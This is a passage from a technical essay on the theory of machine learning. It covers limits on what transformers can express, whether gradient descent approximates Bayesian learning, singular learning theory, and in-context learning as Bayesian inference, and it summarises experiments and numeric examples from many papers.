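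The shell game is an example. Someone repeatedly swaps pairs among five objects, and a player has to say where one of them ended up. A player who follows the swaps in order needs to remember only the current arrangement, which is one of 120. A table listing the answer for every sequence of 20 swaps would need 10²⁰ entries. A transformer processes all the swaps together, layer by layer, and if the conjecture is true, no fixed number of layers is enough for games of every length. Computer programs that repeatedly swap the values of variables present the same problem.

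Merrill and colleagues trained small networks on code-like versions of this task. The transformer's accuracy dropped rapidly as the number of updates grew, while the recurrent network, which carries a memory of fixed size from one token to the next, remained nearly perfect. When the task was to look up one bit in a long list, the transformer was nearly perfect, but the recurrent network got only 83% right with 64 bits and 68% with 128 (guessing would get 50%). Only the hybrid did well on both tasks and on a third that combined them.

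An architecture without such limits would be hard to train. Developers can train transformers on enormous amounts of text because the hardware processes all the tokens of a passage in parallel. Merrill and colleagues point out that, under another standard conjecture, an architecture able to express every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time could not effectively process long sequences in parallel. Making transformers larger therefore won't remove the restriction, although a deeper one can handle longer games.

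Written-out reasoning does lift this limit. A model that writes down the new arrangement after each swap only has to apply one swap at a time to the arrangement it wrote last, so the number of consecutive steps it can take grows with the length of what it writes. Extra tokens alone are not enough, because transformers given blank tokens still can't go beyond TC⁰. Theorists have constructed transformers that can carry out any computation when they can read back their intermediate results.

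This helps an agent that can reason before it acts, but not a model in ordinary pretraining, which has to predict the next token of someone else's text without writing out any reasoning first. Even an agent that can express any computation has to finish it in the time available, so Kosoy's argument about the compute needed to run an exact model is unaffected.

### How small a permanent failure can look

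Merrill and colleagues use a simple model of language to connect these limits with the scaling law. Predicting text consists of many separate tasks, and each token depends on exactly one of them. Suppose that a token costs 4 nats before the network has learned its task and 1.5 nats afterwards. If 1% of tasks are beyond the architecture, and the network can never get their cost below 3.5 nats, the loss levels off at

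0.99 × 1.5 + 0.01 × 3.5 = 1.52 nats,

compared with 1.50 for an architecture that can express everything. The 95% interval for the transformer's E in their experiments runs from 1.52 to 1.58 even with fixed exponents, so a difference of 0.02 would be very hard to detect. Yet it could mean that an agent never masters one task in a hundred.

Merrill and colleagues think a milder version fits their results better, in which a network can eventually do as well on the inexpressible tasks by memorising the answers to common inputs, but needs more data. They caution against taking the model's exact numbers seriously. If they are right, the failures will be on unusual inputs, which contribute little to the average loss.

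### Whether networks are converging on one model

The platonic representation hypothesis, which Jeen sets against the big world hypothesis, relies on a different kind of evidence. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that as networks grow and learn more tasks, fewer representations work for all of those tasks, so different networks should come to represent the world in similar ways.

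To test this, they took about 1,000 pictures with captions. A vision network turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same for each caption. For each pair, they used the vision network's numbers to find the ten nearest pictures and the language model's numbers to find the ten nearest captions. They then counted how many other pairs had both their picture and their caption among these. The overlap was greater for language models that were better at predicting text.

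At best, the networks shared about 16% of neighbours, compared with about 1% expected by chance. They clearly have something in common, even though one learned only from pictures and the other only from text. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining difference is mostly noise or a sign that the networks represent the world quite differently. They also acknowledge that pictures and text carry different information, which may limit how far the networks can converge.

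Even complete agreement wouldn't show that networks are approaching the true process. Two copies of Laplace's rule applied to different stretches of an alternating sequence will both converge to a forecast of one half and miss the pattern. Large networks have similar architectures and train on overlapping data, so some of their agreement may also come from shared limitations.

Networks with similar losses can also differ in their capabilities. Merrill and colleagues' transformer and hybrid, each with about 7 billion parameters, finished pretraining with losses of 2.17 nats for the transformer and 2.14 for the hybrid. After the same context-extension procedure, the transformer scored 70.9 and the hybrid 76.9 on a test of finding and using information in 64,000 tokens of text.

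## Does gradient descent find the best predictor a network can represent?

A larger network can represent more predictors, but training still has to find a good one. A Bayesian mixture avoids this search by running all its hypotheses at once. Gradient descent adjusts a single setting of the weights and may end up far from the best one.

### Three kinds of error

A trained network's loss on new data exceeds the entropy of the data by

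excess loss = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error.

Approximation error is the excess loss of the best network in the class. Estimation error is the further loss from choosing the network that does best on a finite training sample, which may not do best on new data. Optimization error is the loss added because training doesn't find the network that does best on the sample. In Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, the term for network size describes approximation error, and the term for data combines estimation and optimization error.

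Best-in-class guarantees in learning theory usually bound estimation error. Suppose a learner tests 1,000 fixed image classifiers on 10,000 random images and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. With 95% probability, all 1,000 measured error rates are within 2.3 percentage points of the true ones, so the chosen classifier is at most 4.6 points worse than the best of the 1,000, even if they all make some mistakes.

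This guarantee applies to an ideal learner that tests every candidate. Nobody can test every setting of a million 16-bit weights, and for a class of that size the same formula gives a maximum gap of more than 4,000 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. An overparameterized network has many weight settings that fit the training data perfectly, and some of them fail badly on new data. How well the network predicts new data therefore depends on which setting gradient descent finds.

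### A problem that is realizable but out of reach

A parity function outputs whether the number of 1s in some secret subset of its input bits is odd. With 100 input bits there are 2¹⁰⁰ parities, or about 10³⁰. A network with about 100 hidden units can represent any of them exactly, so learning one is a realizable problem. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong parities, so 120 examples almost certainly identify the right one. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, can then find it quickly.

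Gradient descent fails when the secret subset is large. It learns from correlations between the labels and quantities that the network computes. Write the labels as +1 and −1, and let g be any function of the input with values between −1 and 1. Then

sum over all parities of (average of label × g)² ≤ 1.

The squared correlations with the 10³⁰ parities sum to at most 1, so a typical correlation is at most about 10⁻¹⁵, and detecting it would take about 10³⁰ examples. A network that used 49 of the 50 relevant bits would still predict no better than chance, so you couldn't tell from its loss that it was close.

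Parities over small subsets are easier to learn because there are fewer candidates, only 161,700 if 3 of the 100 bits matter. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reviews a proof that two-layer networks can learn such sparse parities with about as few examples as any method that relies on correlations of this kind. It also describes the staircase property, which makes some functions of many bits learnable because smaller groups of those bits already correlate with the label. A network can then learn the function by adding one bit at a time, which it can't do with a pure parity.

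Gradient descent can therefore fail even when the problem is realizable. This matters less for an agent that can use tools, since a coding agent could solve the parity problem by writing a program that performs Gaussian elimination.

### When a few wrong labels make learning hard

A half-space classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. A single artificial neuron can do this. If a half-space classifier exists that labels every training example correctly, linear programming finds one efficiently.

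If no half-space classifies every example correctly, the problem can become intractable. Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra proved in 2006 that even when some half-space gets 99% of the examples right, finding one that gets 51% right is NP-hard. Amit Daniely later showed, under an assumption about the hardness of certain random puzzles, that letting the learner use any kind of predictor, not just a half-space, doesn't help.

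This result challenges the view that competing with the best available predictor is enough. Under an agnostic guarantee, enough data identify a nearly best hypothesis, but non-realizability may make it impossible for any efficient method to find that hypothesis, even in a class as simple as half-spaces. However, the proofs concern the worst possible data, and neural networks regularly learn from data with some wrong labels. Natural data are evidently easier to learn from than the worst case, although no theorem specifies in advance which data will be easier.

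### Does training sample from a Bayesian posterior?

Gradient descent might approximate Bayesian learning well enough to share some of its guarantees. The usual form, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes each step from a small random batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) notes that if this noise had a constant size and were equal in all directions, SGD would draw samples from a Bayesian posterior over the weights, perhaps a sharpened or flattened one. Real gradient noise has neither property, so experiments are needed to test whether SGD still resembles Bayesian sampling.

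In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of finding a network that fits its training data perfectly. The first was ordinary training from random initial weights. The second was drawing weights from the same initial distribution until a network fit the data, which is exact Bayesian sampling with that distribution as the prior. Because this would take far too long, they estimated its results with a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

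In their main experiment, the researchers trained networks on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They then recorded each network's answers on 100 new images and treated each distinct list of answers as a function, so about 10³⁰ functions were possible. They trained up to a million networks and counted how often each function appeared.

The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and random sampling. Their probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten, whereas the average function had a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. SGD made errors on 1.88% of the new images and random sampling on 1.61%. Mingard and colleagues concluded that most of the network's useful bias exists before training starts, and that the choice of optimizer matters less. The networks were small and wide, and each task had only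 two labels.

### A preference for simple functions

If the bias exists before training, it must come from how weights translate into functions. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Communications*, 2025) examined this with networks that map seven bits to a yes or no. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs and so 2¹²⁸ functions, nearly all of them complex.

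With small initial weights, random networks favoured simple functions strongly enough to offset the much greater number of complex ones, so simple and complex functions came up about equally often. Larger initial weights weakened this preference. Each of the simplest functions was still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but there were so many more complex functions that random networks almost always computed a complex one.

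The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the rest. The networks with the weaker preference for simple functions did much worse when the target function was simple, and SGD could not make up the difference. Both kinds did poorly on very complex targets. This is the same dependence on a soft preference that Wilson described, and the preference helps only when the target is also simple. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) cautions that any predictor favours simplicity under some definition of it, so finding such a bias doesn't by itself justify the network's assumptions.

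Other experiments found a larger role for training. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, drew random weights until a network fitted the training data. This method is practical only for very small training sets, because random answers match n yes/no labels with probability 1/2ⁿ. Their training sets had at most 32 examples. The networks found this way did worse on new data than those trained by SGD.

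The size of the training set may explain much of the disagreement. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) uses a method from statistical physics to estimate how many of the weight settings that fit the training data reach each level of test accuracy. The networks had roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. The table gives the test accuracy of a typical random network that fits the training data and the average for networks trained by full-batch gradient descent, both with the paper's base architecture.

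| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Gradient descent was always ahead, but its lead generally shrank as the training set grew. For one architecture, though, the lead on digits grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues stress that their networks differ from modern ones, so a trend up to 600 images is weak evidence about language models.

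Some differences between SGD and exact sampling come from the optimizer itself. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reports that training with small batches shrinks the weights on irrelevant inputs, while training on all the data at each step requires an explicit penalty to get the same effect. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) argue that common optimizers do not match the posterior within a single basin, a connected region of low loss. They still think it is reasonable to make the weaker claim that the chance of ending up in a given basin follows the basin's volume.

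### One network is not a mixture

The regret bound would not apply even to a perfect posterior sampler, because it covers the average of the hypotheses' forecasts, not the forecast of one hypothesis drawn at random. Suppose the posterior is evenly split between two networks, one of which gives rain a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their average forecast is 0.5, which has a log loss of 1 bit whether or not it rains. A network drawn at random has a log loss of either 0.15 or 3.32 bits, which averages 1.74 bits.

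Exact averaging should therefore beat a single network, at least when the model and prior suit the problem. But in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel, Roth and colleagues approximated the Bayesian posterior for an image classifier and a film-review classifier, and found that the posterior's averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained by SGD.

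Predictions improved with a "cold" posterior, which is the posterior raised to the power 1/T for some temperature T below 1. Setting T = 1/10 is equivalent to counting every training example ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power. The image classifier did best at temperatures below 1/10.

The usual remedy for misspecification is a power below 1, which Jewson describes as a guard against overconfidence. A power above 1 is the opposite adjustment, and it makes sense if the data are more informative than the model assumes.

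Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, traced most of the effect to a mismatch of this kind. Developers often augment their data with altered copies of each image, such as mirrored ones, but the Bayesian formula counts each image only once. The researchers left out augmentation and used a much more exact sampling method, which ran on 512 specialised processors and took as much computation as 60 million ordinary training passes through the images. The ordinary posterior then beat both a single SGD network and an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks.

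But on heavily corrupted images, the exact posterior did worse than a single SGD network, and cooling it helped. The dispute continues. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that the benefit of cooling depends on the architecture and persists in some models without data augmentation. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that colder posteriors also improved agents that learned to play small versions of Atari games.

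### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory is a mathematical account of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks, where many weight settings can compute the same function. Its central quantity is the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the Bayesian mixture gives to the training data. The free energy is thus the mixture's total log loss. For large n,

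free energy ≈ n·L + λ·log n,

where n is the number of examples and L is the average loss of the best weight setting. The second term is therefore the mixture's regret. (The full formula has smaller terms as well.)

The learning coefficient λ measures how precisely the weights must be set. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so halving ε requires about λ more bits of precision. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2. Laplace's rule has one parameter, so λ is 1/2, and its regret over n flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time grows as half of log n.

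In a network, λ can be much smaller than d/2. Suppose a network's output depends on two weights, a and b, only through their product, and the best product is zero. Either weight can then take any value as long as the other is zero. The learning coefficient λ is 1/2, whereas an ordinary model with two parameters would have a coefficient of 1.

The formula can also compare two regions of the same network's weights. For example, one region might have a loss of 0.51 nats per example and λ = 10, and the other a loss of 0.50 nats per example and λ = 100.

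| Examples | Free energy of the simpler region | Free energy of the more accurate region |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,192 | 5,921 |
| 104,000 | 53,155 | 53,155 |
| 1,000,000 | 510,138 | 501,382 |

The posterior puts more weight on the region with the lower free energy, so it switches to the more accurate region after about 104,000 examples. This can happen even if neither region contains the true process. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) similarly concludes, from the theory of data compression, that the features a simplicity-biased learner prefers depend on how much data it has. A learner with too few examples may rely on a simple feature that is only a coincidence of the training data.

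The theory describes Bayesian learners, so a network trained by SGD may not switch at the same point. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* lists two further assumptions, that the loss is an analytic (very smooth) function of the weights and that the data are drawn independently from one distribution.

### When the best hypothesis is false

Singular learning theory needs a further condition when the truth is outside the class. Call the log loss of a weight setting on an example, minus that of the best setting, its extra loss. Sumio Watanabe, who founded the theory, showed that the standard formulas hold if there is some constant c > 0 such that, for every setting,

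average extra loss ≥ c × average of (extra loss)².

This normally holds when the true process is in the class. It can also hold when the true process is outside the class, but not if two different predictors tie for best, because one then has zero average extra loss relative to the other but a positive average squared extra loss.

Suppose a learner considers only two coins, which land heads with probability 1/3 and 2/3, and the real coin is fair. Both hypotheses lose about 1.085 bits per flip on average. If they start with equal weight, the odds in favour of the second are exactly

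2^(heads − tails).

After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the learner is almost certain of one false hypothesis, at odds of around 10³⁰ to 1. The difference is a random walk that keeps returning to zero, so the learner will eventually become just as certain of the other. The endless oscillation that Demski and Garrabrant describe can therefore happen with independent flips of an ordinary coin.

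An equal mixture of the two hypotheses would have been exactly right. The class isn't convex, because it excludes that mixture, and Bayes' rule doesn't keep the weights on the two hypotheses equal.

Mixtures cause a different failure in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiments, where the model wrongly assumes constant noise and the posterior shifts towards complicated curves. In the simplest experiment, half of the data points had x = 0 and y = 0 exactly, and the rest had random x values and noise in y. The learner considered polynomial curves of degree up to 50, and the best one, a flat line at zero, started with substantial prior weight. Yet after 100 points, the learner's averaged predictions had a much larger squared error than the flat line.

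The learner still did well on log loss. Its mixture of complicated curves gave the data a higher probability than the flat line did, although the individual curves were poor hypotheses. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression and conclude that standard Bayes is fine for someone who cares only about log loss. The failure can't arise in a convex class, because no mixture of its members can beat the best member. In one version with a single large model, the learner did recover, but only after far more data than a correct model would have needed. Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often the failure happens with real data.

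The set of predictors that a network of fixed size can represent is generally not convex either, because averaging two networks' forecasts usually takes a larger network. An ensemble can therefore predict better than any single network of that size, so good averaged forecasts don't show that the individual networks have found the best hypothesis.

### From weights to short programs

*Proof idea*, a sketch posted online in February 2025, proposes that Bayesian learning on transformers or recurrent networks is a form of Solomonoff induction over programs of limited length, running time and memory. The argument starts from the fact that short programs can be padded with unused bits. Suppose all 1,000-bit programs are equally likely. If a function needs only 100 bits, the other 900 can take any value, so at least 2⁹⁰⁰ programs compute it and its prior weight is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Simple functions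 therefore get more weight, even though nobody built in a preference for them. If a network can run programs stored in its weights, the weights that a short program leaves unused might favor simple functions in the same way.

In the comments, a researcher in singular learning theory objected that program length usually enters Bayesian theory through the prior. In models with continuous weights, the prior affects only a constant term, which becomes negligible next to λ·log n as n grows. The sketch's writer replied that free weights create the preference for short programs even under a uniform prior. By the end of the exchange, program length looked like an upper limit on λ, up to a constant factor and a fixed overhead for running programs.

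*From SLT to AIT*, a follow-up from September 2025, proves part of the proposal. Choose any setting of the network's weights as a reference. Let v be the share of all weight settings whose log-probabilities match the reference's to within ε on every possible input. Then, in bits,

mixture's total loss ≤ reference's total loss + n·ε + log₂(1/v).

This is the earlier regret bound for mixtures, with a volume of weights in place of a single hypothesis's prior weight. It holds without realizability or independent data. For example, if v is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and ε is 0.001 bits, the mixture's total loss over a million predictions is at most 2,000 bits higher than the reference's. The bound could be much weaker for real networks, because v includes only weight settings that agree with the reference on all inputs, even ones that never occur. Nobody has yet measured v for a real network.

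The link to programs depends on two unproved conjectures. The first is that a bounded Solomonoff inductor can do nearly as well as any network it has the resources to simulate, which is roughly right according to the follow-up. The second is that Bayesian learning on a network can do nearly as well as any bounded program. This is probably false for arbitrary architectures, and an attempted proof for transformers that write out their reasoning failed. The padding argument is also somewhat weaker because an unused neuron has to stay switched off, so its weights are not entirely free.

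Even a proof of both conjectures would not apply to gradient descent. The original sketch calls gradient descent a "cheap bargain bin" approximation of Bayesian learning, and gives parities as an example of something Bayesian learning can do but SGD can't.

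## In-context learning as Bayesian inference, inside and outside the training mixture

Even if gradient descent is a poor substitute for Bayesian learning over a network's weights, the trained network can still be a good Bayesian learner over the text in its context. An agent facing a new codebase or user relies mostly on this in-context learner, so it matters which hypotheses the learner has and what it does when none of them is right.

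### Why training on many tasks produces a mixture

Ortega, Wang and colleagues published the central argument in 2019, and *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* explains it. The argument applies to any training in which each sequence comes from a randomly drawn task and the network sees the sequence but not the task, as in the earlier loop with random coins.

Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Each training sequence comes from repeatedly flipping one coin chosen at random, so out of 1,000 sequences, about 500 come from each coin. About 450 of the first coin's sequences start with heads, and about 405 of those have heads again on the second flip. For the second coin, the counts are about 50 and 5. So of the roughly 500 sequences that start with heads, about 410, or 82%, have heads on the second flip.

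Log loss is lowest when forecasts match frequencies, so a network that minimises it must forecast 0.82 after one head. Bayes' rule gives the same number, because one head raises the first coin's weight from 0.5 to 0.9, which makes the mixture's forecast 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Nobody has to build Bayes' rule into the network, because the frequencies in the training data already follow it.

The general proof is short. Write p(τ) for the probability of drawing task τ, and p(x | τ) for the probability that this task produces the sequence x. To a learner that can't see the task, sequences arrive with probability

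ξ(x) = sum over all τ of p(τ) · p(x | τ).

Since expected log loss is entropy plus KL divergence, it is lowest only when the predictor equals the mixture ξ. Dividing the mixture's probability for a sequence by its probability for all but the last symbol gives

forecast = sum over all τ of (posterior weight of τ) × (forecast of τ).

The distribution of training tasks serves as the prior. In 2021, Xie and colleagues applied this idea to language by modelling pretraining text as a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes driven by an unobserved state. On this account, the examples in a prompt help a language model infer what kind of text it has been given.

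The proof assumes that some setting of the weights computes the mixture and that training finds it. The first assumption is realizability at the level of the weights, where the true process is the entire mixture. Both assumptions can fail for reasons already described. If the training tasks include long shell games or large parities, the ideal mixture contains those hypotheses, but a transformer that answers directly may be unable to represent the shell games, and gradient descent may never find the parities.

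A network can also hold the right information and use it badly. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) splits a network's excess log loss into two parts. One comes from information lost in the network's internal summary of the context, and the other from errors in turning that summary into a forecast.

### Networks compared with exact Bayes

For some sources of data, researchers can compute the exact Bayesian forecast and compare a trained network's forecast with it. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reviews several such tests. In 2020 Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on flips of random coins. The networks' forecasts matched the exact ones, and their internal states corresponded to counts of heads and tails.

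A harder test used coins whose bias changes at unannounced moments. The exact forecaster has to consider every possible history of changes. LSTMs and transformers with frozen weights closely matched its predictions, and they quickly dropped their old estimate after a change. So a frozen network can learn to track a changing process, provided it was trained on changing processes. The networks also learned the particular prior they were trained on. Those trained on one distribution of change points did worse on data from another, as does the exact algorithm for the first distribution.

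The transformers mentioned earlier, which matched exact Bayes at their training length but failed on longer sequences, were predicting Markov sources with a varying length of memory. LSTMs got worse more gradually on the same sequences. The transformers probably failed because of how they encode positions, since the longer sequences included positions that were absent from training.

These experiments with small networks and simple sources show that the proof's two assumptions can hold almost exactly, at least when the researcher chooses tasks that the network can handle.

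### A training mixture made of programs

If the training tasks become the hypotheses, a developer could try to include every computable task. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues ran random bits as programs on a universal computer and trained networks on the output. The probability that such output begins with a string x is Solomonoff's prior for x, so a perfectly trained network would perform Solomonoff induction.

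The actual experiment had to limit the length of the programs and the number of steps they could run. Most random programs also print something trivial, but Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that the programs need not be uniformly random. Roughly, any computable way of generating them still gives a universal prior if it can produce every finite program and the probability of a program shrinks to zero as its length grows. Choosing program symbols with a simple Markov model, in which each symbol depends on the previous two, yielded 137 times as many non-trivial programs.

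Training on this data helped the networks with other tasks, such as reversing a string, modular arithmetic and the Markov sources. This gives some support to the view that a broad enough mixture can cover most of what a learner will encounter. But the universality theorem applies in the limit of unlimited programs and running time, and the weight on any given task can still be small, depending on how the programs are chosen.

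### A coherence test for large models

Nobody can compute the exact mixture for a large language model's training data, but Bayesian forecasts must still satisfy certain identities. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested one of these identities in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* It applies to exchangeable data, where the order of the observations carries no information.

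Laplace's rule illustrates the identity. After 3 heads in 4 flips, the rule gives heads a probability of 2/3. Now let it invent the next flip from its own forecast and update on the result. With probability 2/3 it invents a head and moves to 5/7, and with probability 1/3 it invents a tail and moves to 4/7. The average is

2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3,

exactly where it started. This is the martingale property. Invented data contain no information, so on average they must leave the forecast unchanged.

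Falck and colleagues illustrate why this matters with the example of a drug trial of 100 patients. After 50 patients, the company uses a language model to simulate the outcomes of the other 50 many times, and continues the trial only if the treatment looks good enough on average across the simulations. If the model's forecasts drift as it conditions on the outcomes it has generated, the company's decision depends on that drift.

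The tests covered Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. In the coin-flip test, the models saw 50 real flips and continued the sequence. Over 25 generated flips, most models behaved like the Bayesian reference, with GPT-4 the main exception, but over 100 generated flips they departed from it more often. When the data were numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated from the Bayesian reference in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

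A separate test measured how fast the models' uncertainty about the coin fell as they saw more flips. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 fell more slowly than Bayes' rule requires, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few flips.

Some of these results are unsurprising even if the models are nearly Bayesian. As Falck and colleagues note, a small chance of a lapse at each step accumulates. With a 1% chance per flip, the chance of at least one lapse is 22% over 25 flips and 63% over 100. Lists of flips in human writing also may not be exchangeable, since people who make up such lists alternate between heads and tails too often. A Bayesian model trained on human writing that gives this possibility substantial weight can fail the test without breaking Bayes' rule, though it would still be unsuitable for the drug trial.

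Defenders of the Bayesian account have made two replies. The first, in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, is that the proof predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the optimum of training, so the violations measure how far real models are from that optimum. This is consistent, but it means no such test on a real model could refute the theory.

The other reply puts a price on the violations. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesians, because their forecasts change when someone reorders the examples. They then ask what this costs in log loss. After 256 examples, the forecasts of Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.020 bits per prediction relative to exact Bayes on yes/no data and 0.039 bits on data with four outcomes. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the losses were 0.011 and 0.022 bits.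 (These forecasts include a small safety margin that mixes in 1% of a uniform guess.)

The smaller model's extra loss is very small in absolute terms, but it is about seven times as large as the loss from not knowing the coin's bias, which for Laplace's rule is only about 0.003 bits per flip after 256 flips.

Large inconsistencies can also add little to log loss. Suppose the right forecast is 0.7, and a model gives 0.6 when the examples come in one order and 0.8 when they come in another. This adds an average of only 0.036 bits of loss per prediction, and averaging the two forecasts would remove it. But a company that continues its trial only if the forecast is above 0.75 would make opposite decisions depending on the order. Chlon and colleagues are right that regret stays low despite these violations, but some uses need more than low regret, as Falck and colleagues argue.

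The gap of 0.02 bits also looks very different from the one Zenil and colleagues measured, where the median model fell 1.5 bits per digit behind a one-line predictor. Zenil and colleagues picked each model's worst stream, while Chlon and colleagues averaged over typical ones.

### What no prompt can select

An exact Bayesian trained only on fixed coins gives every other hypothesis a prior weight of zero, and no data can raise that weight. It will therefore never learn to forecast the switches in the doubling blocks, whatever prompt it is given.

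Prompting works well for a single task in the training mixture. For example, starting a coin predictor's context with 70 heads and 30 tails prepares it for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reviews a proof that, for any single task with positive prior weight, some prompt will concentrate the posterior on that task.

Prompting may fail to make a network forecast for a mixture of two such tasks, even if it works for each task alone. Suppose a network has learned Laplace's rule and its user wants forecasts for the bag with the 90% and 10% coins. The ideal forecast for heads is 1/2 on the first flip and 0.82 after one head. The network forecasts 1/2 on the first flip only if the prompt contains equal numbers of heads and tails. With no prompt, its forecast after one head is 2/3, and with five heads and five tails in the prompt, it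 is 7/13, or about 0.54. Longer balanced prompts bring its forecasts closer to those for a single fair coin, so getting the ideal forecasts requires changing the weights.

### Regression problems that were not in training

These limits apply to an exact Bayesian, and a real network may usefully depart from one. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found a case in which transformers solved tasks that had zero weight in their training mixture (*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*).

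Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. Each example consisted of eight random inputs and a target, which was the weighted sum of the inputs plus some noise. The network received up to 16 examples and had to predict each target from the examples before it. The researchers drew a fixed set of M tasks from a bell-curve distribution, trained the network on those alone, and then tested it on new tasks from the same distribution.

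Two exact predictors were the baselines. The memorising predictor is the Bayesian mixture over the M training tasks, which has the lowest possible training loss. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that here equals the Bayesian mixture over all possible tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions approached those of ridge regression much faster than the memorising predictor's did. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training longer on the same tasks made the transformer more like the memorising predictor, whereas above the threshold it made the transformer more like ridge regression. Above the threshold, the transformer also solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression does.

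With 32,768 tasks, the standard run contained about 3,900 sequences per task, so the network had plenty of data to learn the list of tasks. Storing the list takes about 262,000 numbers, and a transformer of this size has roughly 1.6 million weights. Memorising the list would have lowered the training loss. The network could solve new tasks because it had not reached the optimum that the proof describes.

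The researchers modified the memorising predictor by replacing each stored task with a small cloud of similar ones. Even with the best width for the clouds, it did worse than the transformer on new tasks.

The threshold also rose slowly as tasks became harder, from about 2¹⁴ with 8 inputs to 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the training tasks can't have covered it, and the network must have learned what they had in common.

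The new tasks were not on the training list, and Raventós and colleagues call them fundamentally new, but each was still a linear rule with the same noise, drawn from the same normal distribution as the training tasks. In that sense, the network had learned a broader mixture in which the new tasks were realizable. The experiment doesn't show that the network could handle a different kind of problem, such as one where the target depends on the product of two inputs.

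### When networks memorise and when they generalise

The puzzle is why a network would prefer the predictor with the higher training loss. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They treat the network's forecast as a weighted average of the memorising and generalising predictors, with weights given by

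log odds of memorising = γ · N^(1−α) · (loss advantage of memorising) − (complexity penalty).

Here N is the amount of training. The memorising predictor has to store every task, so its penalty grows with the number of tasks. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data. They fitted only three constants, α, γ and one for the strength of the penalty.

Early in training, the penalty outweighs the loss advantage and the network generalises. As N grows, the loss advantage can overtake the penalty, and the network switches to memorising. This resembles the switch from a simple region of the weights to a more accurate one in singular learning theory. If α were 1/2, doubling the penalty while keeping the loss advantage the same would make the switch happen at four times the N.

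The formula predicted the networks' outputs very well, explaining 97% of the variance in the regression setting. It also helps settle whether the generalising networks should be called Bayesian. Raventós and colleagues called them non-Bayesian because they depart from the best predictor for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that a learner with a prior preference for simple predictors can rationally choose the generalising predictor, so whether the networks count as Bayesian depends on which prior one assumes.

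They disagree about whether networks with very many training tasks move towards memorising those tasks as training continues. In the experiments with draws of coloured balls from urns, such networks still moved slowly towards memorising. Raventós and colleagues saw continued movement towards ridge regression, even when they trained a small network four times as long.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found evidence of two thresholds, which may reconcile these results. They trained two-layer transformers on K ten-state Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. A generalising network finds earlier occurrences of the current state and counts the states that followed them. A memorising network identifies which of the K chains produced the sequence and retrieves that chain's probabilities, which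 takes less context but more storage.

| Number of chains in training | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorises, because that circuit forms first |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Generalises first, then memorises if training continues |
| Above about 7,000 | Generalises for good, apparently because it can't store the chains |

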